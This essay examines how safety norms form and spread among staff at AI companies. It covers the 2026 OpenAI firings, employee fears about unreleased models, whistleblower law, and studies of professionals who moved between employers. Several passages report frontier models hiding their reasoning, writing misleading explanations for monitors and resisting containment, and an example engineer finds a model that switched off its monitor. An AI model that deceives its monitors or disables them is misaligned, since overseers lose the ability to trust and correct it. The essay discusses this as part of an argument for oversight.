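By their own accounts, the three were not fired for obviously similar reasons. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident. He says the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. His reply, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), was that "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for repeatedly warning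 that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which she could still open after she no longer needed it for recruiting. According to their joint letter, she had asked for her access to end, but the IT department didn't remove it, and she told the executive within minutes of accidentally clicking on a sensitive message.

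OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details. In a note reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders repeated that the dismissals were not for raising concerns and added that they forgive good-faith mistakes.

Criticising OpenAI in public was evidently not enough to get someone fired, since hundreds of its employees had signed the petition. Korbak and Balesni stood out more for how closely they worked with people outside the company. This fits both accounts, because someone who talks to outsiders every week has more chances to share something he shouldn't and is also a likely target for managers who dislike outside influence.

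The three seem to have been both cosmopolitans and locals, in Gouldner's terms, and to have thought that working with outside experts was part of being loyal to OpenAI. They wrote that OpenAI had been "much more than a job" and that its mission was central to their lives. They ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan that staff had posted in 2023 in support of Altman.

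The dismissals could discourage other staff whatever the true reason for them, because people act on what they believe will happen to them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired, everyone has to guess what is allowed. An employee who hears Wang's version of the firing by OpenAI may also decide that it is safer not to report her own mistakes.

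The three asked OpenAI to go ahead with placing outside assessors in the company, to keep its models monitorable, and to set clear rules for working with safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed. thezvi objects that it would have said so whether or not it did, and that only actions that required some sacrifice could reassure people. The three had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to abandon its commitment to outside assessors, but it signed its agreements with them in November. It is harder to find out whether staff now feel free to talk to the assessors.

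### The rift over unreleased models

By late November the argument had moved on to unreleased models. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

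Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that those executives would put profit first. But staff also disagreed with each other. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the best models inside the companies and sell only what those models produced.

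An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Keeping models internal would also remove the release, which is when many existing safety norms apply. Our engineer can ask for a delay because there is a release date, a report and a group of people who have to approve the release. If the company starts using the model for its own research without any of these, she may not have a date to push back or anyone to persuade.

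The Axios report also drew a response from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, who said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Two days after the report, Zarkesh published his letter to his former colleagues at Anthropic. He wrote that few people leave the company, so few have had the change of perspective he had after leaving, and he urged his former colleagues to talk to more people elsewhere in the industry. While he worked at Anthropic, he had called its culture a "hive mind", according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report.

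In early December Amodei announced several measures to slow the development of Anthropic's next model, and set out what he thought AI legislation should contain. OpenAI had released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, considered more intelligent than its predecessor but in many ways less useful. Some staff at both companies had wanted to stop all training, but neither company had done so.

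### Can scarce researchers enforce outside norms?

Many people in the AI safety community hope that researchers can make companies follow norms that the companies would not adopt by themselves. The argument runs like this:

1. A frontier company needs top researchers and can't easily replace them.
2. Those researchers can afford to leave, and would.
3. They agree on which safety norms the company should follow.
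4. Executives give way to them because they fear losing them.

If all four premises are true, a norm that starts in an outside community could govern a company even if its leaders don't share it. Curi (2026) makes roughly this case for Axios in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, which describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives and influence what their companies tell governments.

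The first premise is true of some people. The best machine learning researchers are so scarce that in 2025 companies offered a few of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people. But the researchers with the most bargaining power are those who make models more capable, and they aren't necessarily the most worried about safety. Korbak and Balesni co-led an influential paper on monitoring models' reasoning, and OpenAI still dismissed them on the same day as Wang. Researchers could also become easier to replace if AI systems take over more of their work, which is what many of the petition's signatories fear.

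Whether researchers can afford to leave depends partly on their shares. AI companies pay staff largely in shares that become theirs in stages, usually over several years, so someone who resigns early gives up the shares they haven't yet received. Curi says top researchers have negotiated favourable schedules, which makes it easier for them to leave. Most of their colleagues have worse terms. Anthropic's listing in November will eventually let its employees sell shares they already own, so some will be able to retire. Those who keep their shares have a reason to avoid bad publicity. On the day of the Axios report, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time in early trading, although the report may not have been the cause.

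Threatening to leave gives a researcher less leverage if she objects to the whole industry. She could hurt OpenAI by moving to Anthropic, but she would then help Anthropic develop its models faster. If she leaves the field, neither company has her skills, but her colleagues lose someone they were relying on to object next time.

The third premise is the weakest. Mills found that researchers who worry about catastrophe were divided on whether to fix the models, keep them internal or stop training. Hubinger and Zarkesh both took the risks seriously, but one stayed at Anthropic and the other left. Researchers are closer to agreement on modest requests, such as letting independent evaluators in. That may be partly why companies have conceded more on evaluators than on pausing, though evaluators are also less of a burden.

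Curi supports the last premise with examples from OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that favoured AI development, which some researchers had criticised. After resisting regulation, the company began working with state lawmakers, supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, backed an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers and other employees say they helped bring this about.

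OpenAI's explanation is that it has plenty of internal debate, but its policies depend on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly that technology is advancing. People close to the companies gave Curi another reason: executives were facing a political backlash and a series of safety incidents, and since they expected some regulation anyway, they wanted to influence its content.

All three explanations predict the same change at about the same time, so the change alone isn't enough to determine which is right. Some of the evidence for researchers' influence also comes from people with an interest in exaggerating it, such as employees, who like to think that their protests worked. A source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, but a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

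Staff influence is easier to see when staff and outside pressure push a company in opposite directions. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic was trying to reach a deal with the Pentagon after a clash with the administration, and Curi reports that its researchers complicated the effort. If the company had been responding only to political pressure, their objections should have made little difference. But "complicated" is vague, and Curi doesn't say what Anthropic would have agreed to without those objections.

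The argument therefore works best when a few very valuable people want something specific that costs the company fairly little. Cancelling a donation costs almost nothing. Supporting an auditing bill costs more, but the bill would also affect the company's rivals. A long pause would cost far more than either, and researchers would need to be much more united than they were in 2026 to get one.

### What staff may legally say

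Researchers can enforce a norm only if they know when a company has broken it and can tell someone. Our engineer has almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement covering test results. She can say publicly that she is worried, as Korbak did, but if she reveals that the model switched off its monitor, her employer can probably fire her and may sue.

Whistleblower laws make exceptions to such agreements. They traditionally protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. The "Right to Warn" signatories' main complaint was that this did not cover most of the dangers they worried about, which were legal. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, also protects certain employees of frontier developers who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, even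 if the company has broken no rule. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Our engineer might qualify, because she reviews safety tests and the law covers staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But a handful of runs that she can't repeat may not show deception, let alone that level of risk. An engineer on a product team who noticed the same thing might not be covered at all.

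The law protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with the power to investigate. It doesn't list METR, journalists or friends at other companies as recipients. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

If her employer retaliates, she can sue, though a lawsuit takes years. She first has to show that her report contributed to the decision to punish her, which could be difficult if the company fired her without giving a written reason, as Korbak says happened to him. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway, which is a demanding test.

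The law therefore mainly helps staff who raise concerns through official channels. It does little for conversations between safety researchers at different organisations, which give the outside community much of its influence.

### Careful people in a careless company

Many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are frightened of what they are building, but both companies keep building it. A company can act irresponsibly even if everyone in it is responsible, so this does not necessarily mean that the employees are hypocrites or that the companies are more careful than they look.

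Suppose ten engineers each privately think that a model isn't ready for release. The company could replace two of them before the release date, but not three. Each engineer is willing to refuse to work on the model if she expects at least two others to refuse, because then the release will have to wait. Otherwise she would lose her job without delaying it. If they all expect each other to refuse, the company has to wait, but if none of them expects the others to refuse, all ten keep working and the company releases the model even though they all think it isn't ready.

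No manager has to plan this. The company might also have hired people who dislike confrontation, or divided up the work so that only two of the ten have seen the worst results. The most worried engineers might already have left because the job made them miserable. High pay gives those who remain more to lose by refusing. And an engineer who believes her company is safer than its rivals, as Zarkesh did, has an honourable reason to keep it in the lead.

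The company's financial interests push in the same direction. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so a catastrophe that destroys the company costs them no more money than an ordinary bankruptcy, even though it does far more harm to everyone else. A company that considered only its finances might therefore take a small risk of catastrophe to avoid a large risk of bankruptcy.

Real companies don't base their decisions only on finances. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed training a model. Many employees may also disagree with their worried colleagues, or see the work as an ordinary job and have no strong opinion about catastrophe. In that case, most staff would be content with the company's decisions to release its models, and there would be no puzzle to explain.

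If the ten engineers exist, petitions and staff coalitions could help them more than another argument about the danger, because they let each engineer see how many others would refuse. A conditional pledge might work even better. Each engineer would promise to refuse if enough others signed, and the names would stay secret until then, so nobody would have to go first.

Critics should be careful with this argument because it is hard to disprove. If an investigator finds no sign that a company screens out worried applicants, a critic can always reply that the screening was too subtle to find. It is better to ask each of the ten engineers separately what they think of the release and what they believe the other nine think. The company has the problem if each engineer wants to wait but expects the others to carry on, and doesn't have it if most of them are happy to release the model.

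## How to tell the sources apart

Staff at one AI company may report most odd test results while staff at another report few, even if neither company has taught its staff anything. People choose where to work, and careful people may choose the company with a reputation for care. The difference alone therefore doesn't show that the first company's culture caused it.

This kind of sorting is easiest to see among American financial advisers, whose job histories and disciplinary records are public. In *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions*, Gelman and Shoham (2026) studied these records from 2004 to 2019. In a typical year, 15.3% of advisers with clean records left their firm, compared with 17.8% after a case of misconduct there. They tended to move to firms with less misconduct, while advisers with their own misconduct records barely reacted. The more tolerant firms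 therefore ended up with fewer honest advisers, even if no one's honesty had changed.

The advisers may have left more to protect their reputations than out of principle, because they were more likely to leave if the misconduct happened nearby or the media covered it. Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds* describes a similar pattern among employees at all levels of companies that had broken rules. They moved to firms in the same industry with cleaner recent histories, and the researchers called these moves "purposeful sorting rather than random mobility".

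### Adding up the influences

A simple model helps to show what a researcher would have to separate. It treats a person's practice as a sum:

practice = average + employer effect + team effect + outside-community effect + personal remainder

Let "practice" be the percentage of odd results that a person reports. Suppose the average across all AI companies is 60%. Suppose also that our engineer's employer adds 10 points, her team subtracts 5, her outside community adds 8, and factors particular to her add 2. She then reports 75% of odd results.

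A researcher can't observe these effects in one person, so they have to compare many people and ask how much of the variation between them is associated with each source. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If employer effects have a variance of 100, they typically lie about 10 points above or below their mean. The numbers in this table are also invented.

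| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 100 | 20% |
| Team | 120 | 24% |
| Outside community | 100 | 20% |
| Personal remainder | 100 | 20% |
| Overlap between employer and community | 80 | 16% |
| Total | 500 | 100% |

The overlap exists because, in this example, people from cautious communities tend to work for cautious employers. It is twice the covariance of the two effects and belongs to neither source alone. A researcher who compared only company averages would conclude that employers explain more than 36% of the variation, because she would add all of the overlap and some of the community's share to the employers' true share of 20%.

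The shares also depend on who is in the sample. If every company hired only from the same outside community, that community's share would fall to zero because the sample would include no non-members for comparison, even though the community might influence its members' behavior as much as before.

### Two traps

A norm that every company shares produces no difference between companies, even if an outside community created it. For example, all 12 safety policies that METR reviewed in 2025 promised safeguards on released models. If staff at all 12 companies check those safeguards equally carefully, their care is part of the average in the model, so the employer and community effects are both zero. But METR and its allies helped invent this kind of policy. To detect their influence, a researcher would need a comparison group that they hadn't reached, such as ordinary software companies, or the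 same AI companies before 2023.

A company can also get the credit for a norm it took from outside. The idea that dangerous capabilities should trigger safeguards came to Anthropic from the organisation that became METR. Suppose an engineer learns this rule at Anthropic, follows it there, and stops when she moves to a company without it. Comparing her behaviour in the two jobs would correctly identify Anthropic as the reason she followed the rule, but it wouldn't show who thought of it.

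A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and credit the community with a preference that came partly from a company, as the preference for interpretability may have. Dated documents can show whether the company or the community had the preference first, but comparing staff can't.

### Following people who change employers

Researchers can learn more by following people as they change employers. They bring their upbringing, training and convictions with them, so if their practice changes after the move, the workplace is a likely cause.

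Here is an invented example. Staff at company A report 80% of odd results and staff at company B report 40%, a gap of 40 points. People who move from A to B reported 80% before the move and report 56% after it. Their practice has changed by 24 points:

(80 − 56) ÷ (80 − 40) = 24 ÷ 40 = 60%

The workplace accounts for 60% of the gap. The movers would have stayed at 80% if the companies differed only because they attracted different people, and would have dropped to 40% if the workplace accounted for the whole gap.

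The other 40% of the gap, or 16 points, moved with the people. This is not necessarily all selection, because some of them may have learned to report odd results at A and kept the habit. Others may have learned it at university, or may still care what their friends outside the company think. Telling selection from socialisation would require knowing what they did before they joined A.

The 60% also combines the effects of B's culture, the mover's new team, her new manager, B's deadlines and how much trouble it is to file a report. A company with a clumsy reporting form could therefore seem to have a weak norm.

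Researchers need to measure the movers' own practice before they leave. Suppose the people who left A had been its least careful staff and had reported only 60% of odd results there, when A's average was 80%. If they reported 56% after moving, their practice changed by only 4 points. A researcher who compared them with A's average would wrongly report a change of 24 points.

The method rests on several assumptions, any of which could fail in an AI company.

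| Assumption | How it could fail | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changed when the person moved | She was already tired of raising problems and moved to get away from them | See whether her reporting had begun to fall before she left |
| Movers react as other staff would | People who change jobs are unusually adaptable | Compare movers with stayers when their own company changes a rule |
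| Reporting means the same thing at both companies | B counts a chat message as a report and A doesn't | Show staff at both companies the same set of results |
| Moves in either direction have equal effects | It is easier to stop reporting than to start | See whether people who move from B to A go from 40% to 64% |
| The workplaces themselves stay the same | So many people arrive from A that they change B | Track B's longer-serving staff separately |

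Most of these checks need records from before people changed jobs. A researcher who starts by interviewing them in their new jobs will have only their memories. Medical researchers have had much better data.

### Cardiologists who moved

Doctors can treat a heart attack with drugs first and see whether they work, or quickly insert a thin tube into the arteries of the heart, a procedure called cardiac catheterisation. American regions differ a lot in how often their doctors choose catheterisation. In *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, Molitor (2016) asked whether the regions or the doctors themselves explained this difference.

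Molitor used 1998 to 2012 records from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. They covered 19,945 cardiologists, 3,089 of whom moved between the country's 306 hospital regions. Heart attacks suited the study because they are emergencies, so patients rarely travel far for treatment or pick a cardiologist whose style they like. Differences in doctors' choices are therefore less likely to come from differences in their patients. Molitor also left out each doctor's own patients when he calculated a region's rate, since otherwise he would have been comparing doctors partly with themselves.

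He first checked whether aggressive doctors had sought out aggressive regions. If they had, they should already have been treating more patients aggressively before they moved. But in the eight years before the move, doctors who started in the same region practised much alike, whether they later went to a more or less aggressive region.

After the move, their practice changed by about 0.65 percentage points for each point of difference between the two regions. A doctor who moved from a region that used early catheterisation for 40% of patients to one that used it for 50% would increase their own use by about 6.5 percentage points. When Molitor compared hospitals instead of regions, the figure was about 0.8. The journal version, Molitor (2018), gives the change as 0.6 to 0.8 points in the first year.

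An error in measuring the workplace could make people look less responsive to it than they are. For example, a doctor might choose the one hospital in a new region that works like their old one. Molitor therefore also measured how far doctors who had moved still differed from their new colleagues. This put an upper limit of about 0.83 on the share of the original difference that disappeared, so doctors seem to have kept at least a sixth of it.

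Nearly all of the change came in the first year, and the doctors did not drift further towards local practice after that. Those who moved late in their careers adapted about as much as those who moved early. They seem to have responded to something that was there when they arrived, such as their colleagues' expectations, the hospital's procedures or its staffing. The pattern is hard to explain by doctors gradually learning a new region's beliefs about good medicine. A lack of equipment alone doesn't explain it either, because the results hardly changed when Molitor looked only at hospitals that could perform the procedure.

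One of the assumptions in the table failed. Doctors who moved to less aggressive hospitals kept more of their old style than doctors who moved to more aggressive ones, and averaging the two groups would hide this difference. An AI company could have a similar asymmetry, and it would matter a lot whether careful people become careless more easily than the reverse.

Molitor's study is strong evidence that a workplace can quickly change what experienced professionals do. It is weaker evidence about norms, because the records show which treatment a patient received but not whether the cardiologist expected colleagues to disapprove of a different choice.

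### Inspectors who changed garages

Vehicle inspectors responded much less to their workplace. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, studied emissions tests in a large northern US state in 2003 and 2004. Private garages ran the tests, and some had a reason to pass polluting cars illegally, because customers tend to return to a garage that has passed their car.

Of 14,766 inspectors, 1,104 worked for more than one garage. Pierce and Snyder used the results of each garage's other inspectors to estimate how lenient it was, adjusting for the age, mileage and model of the cars. When an inspector went to a garage whose pass rate was 10 points higher, the inspector's own rate rose by only about 1.8 points. The rise came almost immediately, as the change did with the cardiologists.

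The effect was more than three times as large at garages that did over 1,000 tests in the two years as at smaller ones. Pierce and Snyder suggest that large garages may have more formal rules or better monitoring. Inspectors who did the most tests changed the least.

Inspectors don't choose jobs at random, and Pierce and Snyder warn that dishonest ones may have looked for lenient garages. They also tried to separate the influence of the garage from that of coworkers on duty the same day, but gave up because the garages were too small. On nearly half of the days, only one inspector was on duty. A researcher would have the same trouble studying a start-up where the safety team and the company are almost the same people.

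The share that followed the workplace was about 18% for the inspectors and 65–80% for the cardiologists. The two studies measured different behaviour in different ways, but the figures are too far apart for either to be a safe guess for AI staff.

### Advisers whose firms merged

People who change employers usually choose their new colleagues too. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) studied an exception, mergers between financial advice firms. The merging firms may combine their offices in a city, which gives advisers new colleagues they didn't choose.

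Dimmock and colleagues explain the method with an imaginary merger between two firms that both have offices in Atlanta and Boston. After the merger, the buyer's Atlanta advisers work alongside new colleagues with a history of misconduct, while its Boston advisers get new colleagues with clean records. If misconduct then rises among the buyer's Atlanta advisers compared with those in Boston, the firm's overall policies can't easily explain it, because both offices have the same employer and went through the same merger.

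The study covered 1999 to 2011 and more than 26,000 confirmed cases of misconduct. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) counted 483 mergers in an earlier draft. Advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in every 1,000 advisers would otherwise have offended, about 14 would. Dimmock and Gerken (2018) estimated in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, a summary for managers, that each case led to another 0.59 cases among colleagues.

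Comparing offices within one firm removes much of the employer effect, and using mergers removes much of the selection effect. Dimmock and colleagues counted only the newcomers' misconduct from before the merger, so that they could tell whether the newcomers had influenced the existing staff or the other way round. In the draft, they also simulated 5,000 random assignments of advisers to offices and concluded that the result was unlikely to be a coincidence.

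The remaining effect is mostly the influence of close colleagues, termed a team effect in the model. But colleagues can influence each other without a norm. An adviser might learn from a new colleague how to cheat without getting caught, even if nobody approves of cheating. The effect was stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity. That would fit either explanation, since people may learn more from those who resemble them and also care more about those people's opinions.

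The study also concerns misconduct, and care may not spread the way misconduct does. Dimmock and Gerken say that honest advisers rarely improve dishonest ones. If the same is true of testers, moving one careful tester onto a careless team might make the tester much less careful without improving the team much.

A merger can also change a firm's average conduct without changing anyone's behaviour. *Misconduct Synergies* (Tookes and Yimfor, 2025) found that misconduct fell after mergers of advice firms as employees with bad records left, many of them for other firms in the industry. Average conduct at an AI company could likewise get worse if careful employees left. Suppose 80 of its 100 engineers always report odd results and the other 20 never do. If 30 of the careful engineers resign, the share who report falls from 80% to 71%, although every engineer who stayed behaves as before.

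### Why AI companies are a harder case

Molitor had 306 regions to compare. If only four frontier companies are worth comparing, there are 12 possible combinations of old and new employer. Following hundreds of people would make each company's average more precise, but there would still be only four companies. They differ in size, products, leaders and age as well as in culture, and a researcher can't separate the effects of that many differences with four cases.

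The number of people who move from one particular company to another may also be small. Suppose a researcher finds 25 people who went from company A to company B and have each since come across one odd result. If 14 of them reported theirs, the rate is the same 56% as before, but the 95% margin of error is about 20 points either way. The workplace might therefore account for anywhere from a tenth of the gap between the companies to all of it.

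Staff at different AI companies also share friends and group chats, so an engineer who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI may still care about the approval of the same people. If she keeps reporting odd results, the reason could be her own convictions or the expectations of her friends at Anthropic. A cardiologist who moves to another state is probably less influenced by former colleagues.

AI staff also often move because of safety, and safety researchers often choose companies by how they treat risk. Molitor's method worked well partly because doctors, by contrast, didn't seem to choose regions by how heart attacks were treated there. Someone who leaves because her employer ignored a warning may become more careful in her next job, whatever her new colleagues do. Her old employer would have caused the change, but it would look like the new employer's influence.

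Finally, AI companies change quickly. A person who joined OpenAI in December 2026, after the events of July to November, entered quite a different workplace from one who had joined in June. A researcher could compare each newcomer with the staff employed in the month they joined, but might have only two or three newcomers to study.

### Observations that would still help

A researcher who can't estimate the shares precisely can still look for facts that one source would explain much better than the others.

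New recruits are a good place to start, because their employer has had little time to teach them. In a hypothetical case, recruits from the AI safety community report 80% of odd results in their first month, and other recruits report 40%. If both groups report about 75% a year later, the company has probably taught the second group. If the gap is still 40 points, the company has probably relied on hiring instead. A researcher would also have to track people who leave, because the second group's average would rise if its less careful members quit.

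People who change teams inside a company can help separate the team's influence from the employer's. If an engineer stops reporting odd results after moving from testing to a product team, the company's general culture is an unlikely explanation, because her employer hasn't changed. But her duties have, so it would be better to compare her with people who moved between two product teams. The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team created something like one of Dimmock's mergers, since some research groups received former safety researchers and others didn't. If reporting rose only in the groups that received them, that would suggest that close colleagues influence reporting, unless managers had sent the researchers to groups already interested in safety.

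It is harder to show that an outside community caused a norm, because people who are already cautious may be more likely to join. The community's training programmes offer one way to address this problem. The MATS programme rejects most applicants, and those it narrowly accepts are probably similar to those it narrowly rejects. If people from both groups later work at AI companies and the accepted group reports odd results more often, the programme is a plausible cause. But the programme may also have helped its members get jobs on more careful teams, so the researcher would need to compare people who do similar work.

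A change in one company's rules can help tell the sources apart if other companies can serve as a comparison. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. If its staff then became less willing to ask for delays while OpenAI's staff did not, this would suggest that they had been relying on the promise. If OpenAI's staff also became less willing, stronger competition would be a better explanation. If Anthropic's staff went on asking for delays as often as before, their willingness probably came from somewhere else, such as their team, their friends outside the company or their own convictions.

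The order in which people adopt a practice can point to its source. Suppose engineers at three companies start saving the full record of every run in which a model interferes with its monitor. If the first engineers to do this at each company all attended the same workshop, and no employer had yet asked for it, the practice probably came from outside. If it instead began at one company the week after the chief executive praised it, and reached the other two only when people from that company joined them, that employer is the more likely source.

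## Interviews, ethnography and records as evidence

To find out what engineers thought would happen if they ignored a practice, a researcher can ask them, watch them work, or read what they and their employers wrote at the time. The order in which engineers adopt a practice doesn't show this.

Of the 161 studies of responsible AI in industry that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher questions people while watching them work, and two used controlled experiments. There is therefore much more evidence about what practitioners say than about what they do. Deng and colleagues call for longer studies, more ethnography and research inside frontier AI companies, but warn that access to staff is a serious constraint.

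Academics do not yet seem to have answered that call with a study from inside a frontier company. AI researchers' own habits may be part of the reason. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about why their field so rarely studies people. The main obstacles were time, money and access to participants. Some researchers also doubted that such research produces valid results, and technical researchers tended to value it less. The questions were mainly about research on how AI affects people, but anyone studying AI staff will face the same obstacles.

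### Interviews

Researchers can't observe expectations directly, so interviews are usually the best way to learn what people expect of each other. The first difficulty is deciding whom to interview.

An interview study of the usual size can compare teams or companies, but not both. The interview studies in the review by Deng and colleagues had 27 participants on average. If a researcher split 27 interviews among current and former staff of four teams (research, safety, security and product) at one company, she would have about three people in each of the eight groups. If she split the same 27 interviews across four companies, she would have fewer than one person per group at each company.

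The people who agree to talk also differ from those who don't. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Bo and colleagues suspected that their volunteers were already interested in research with human participants. At an AI company, an invitation to talk about safety will probably attract people who are either proud of the company's approach or alarmed by it. Researchers would do better to pick people by team and joining date, ask each of them to suggest a colleague who would disagree, and publish how many people in each team refused.

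Former staff can usually speak more freely than current staff, but they describe the company as it was when they left. Those who resigned in protest are easy to find because they published letters. Researchers should also try to find people who left for other reasons, such as earning a higher salary or living nearer their parents.

The questions matter as much as the sample. "Does your company take safety seriously?" invites an opinion, and the answer may come straight from a company slogan. The psychologist John Flanagan recommended asking about particular events instead, in *The Critical Incident Technique* (1954). A researcher could ask our engineer about the last test result she couldn't explain:

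- Who saw it first, and whom did they tell?
- What did you expect that person to say?
- Who would have been annoyed if you had asked for a delay? Who would have been annoyed if you had kept quiet?
- Did you think of anyone outside the company?
- What happened to the last person who asked for a delay?
- Would you have done the same if your teammates usually ignored such results?

If a tester says that only the other testers would have minded her silence, the norm probably belongs to her team. If she names a friend at METR, the researcher should ask about that friend.

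Even good interview questions only show what people say they would do. In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was strong in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the country with a Chinese couple. They went to 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to ask whether these places would accept Chinese guests, more than nine in ten of those that replied said no. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple, and it is easier to refuse a stranger by post than a polite couple in person. Engineers probably err in the opposite direction and overstate how well they would act, because it is much easier to tell an interviewer that you would report an odd result than to report one when forty colleagues are waiting to launch.

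Knowing how a decision turned out also distorts people's memory of it. They tend to remember an odd result as a glitch if the release went well, and to remember being worried about it if the release went badly. Interviewing two people separately about the same decision helps, as does asking whether either has messages from that week.

### Confidentiality and identification

The engineer's confidentiality agreement may forbid her to show anyone that message, and California's whistleblower law doesn't protect disclosures to academics. An interviewer should therefore ask people not to name models or describe what the models can do. What people expected of each other is less likely to be a trade secret. Staff who can't discuss any real result can discuss a hypothetical one, but their answers will then be closer to opinions.

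Removing names is not enough to hide people in small teams. Suppose 12 people test models for a company, four of them are women, and one of the four joined this year. If a report quotes "a woman who recently joined the testing team", her colleagues will know who said it. Researchers can leave out the joining date, combine several teams under one label, and let participants check how they are described. Researchers should also contact participants through private accounts, since an employer can read messages on its own systems.

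Researchers who interview AI company employees can't promise them complete secrecy. Researchers at Boston College promised former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland that their interviews would stay sealed until they died, but American courts later made the college hand some of the recordings over to the police. AI companies are involved in many lawsuits, and courts could order researchers to hand over interview records in those cases too. Researchers should therefore keep as little identifying material as possible and tell interviewees about this risk before they agree to take part.

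### What watching adds

In an ethnography, a researcher spends weeks or years among the people she studies, often taking part in their work. For *Talking about Machines* (1996), the anthropologist Julian Orr followed the technicians who repaired Xerox's photocopiers. Xerox gave them manuals with step-by-step instructions, but for difficult faults they relied heavily on stories they told each other, often over a meal, about strange machines and how someone had fixed them. Telling a good story also earned a technician respect. Anyone who had read only the manuals would have missed this, and the technicians might not have thought to mention it in an interview.

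An observer at an AI company could see how colleagues react when our engineer mentions her result in a meeting. Perhaps the product manager sighs, the team lead thanks her, and someone jokes about the last person who held up a launch. People often forget such small signs of approval and disapproval within a day. An observer can also see whether staff fill in a risk form before or after they decide on a release.

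*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) used ethnography to study a team developing large language models (LLMs). A researcher joined the team for 12 weeks and took part in its meetings and informal discussions. Being present lets a researcher hear the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. The paper argues that ethnography suits this work because models behave unpredictably and teams keep changing how they evaluate them.

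An ethnographer can't be in many rooms at once, and 12 weeks of fieldwork may include only one important release. People may also be more careful while someone is taking notes. At a company where people communicate mostly on Slack, they might argue about a release online while sitting in silence, so the ethnographer needs access to the channels as well as the office.

### Permission and its price

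Companies that give researchers access usually want to read the results before publication. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes such an arrangement unusually clearly. Its first author was also the company's AI governance officer, and the study centred on a workshop with eight of the company's staff. The participants knew about the dual role and knew that refusing to take part in the research would not affect their jobs. An outside researcher helped run the workshop and took separate notes. The company checked the manuscript for commercially sensitive information but did not edit the findings.

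These are sensible precautions, though staff may still hesitate to criticise a company's AI governance in front of its governance officer. At a frontier company, the review could be a bigger problem. Managers could reasonably say that how a model switched off its monitor is commercially sensitive, or dangerous to publish, and so remove the event the study is about. The researcher and the company should therefore agree before fieldwork starts on what the company may remove, how long it has, and who settles disputes. The researcher should also keep the right to tell readers that the company removed something.

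Companies that agree to such terms are probably the ones that expect to look good. If two companies let a researcher in and two refuse, she learns little about the two that refused.

A researcher can avoid asking the employer for permission by studying staff away from work. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) draws on two years of research among Amazon warehouse workers. The researcher observed three worker-run online communities, interviewed people, read union documents and went to a union event. The AI equivalents would be forums, group chats and conferences. But many of the chats are private, and their members aren't typical of AI staff.

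### A closed weapons laboratory

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons and is harder to enter than an AI company. He had been an anti-nuclear activist until a Livermore scientist impressed him in a debate at a local high school. Three years later, in 1987, he moved to Livermore to begin research for his book *Nuclear Rites*, according to MIT News.

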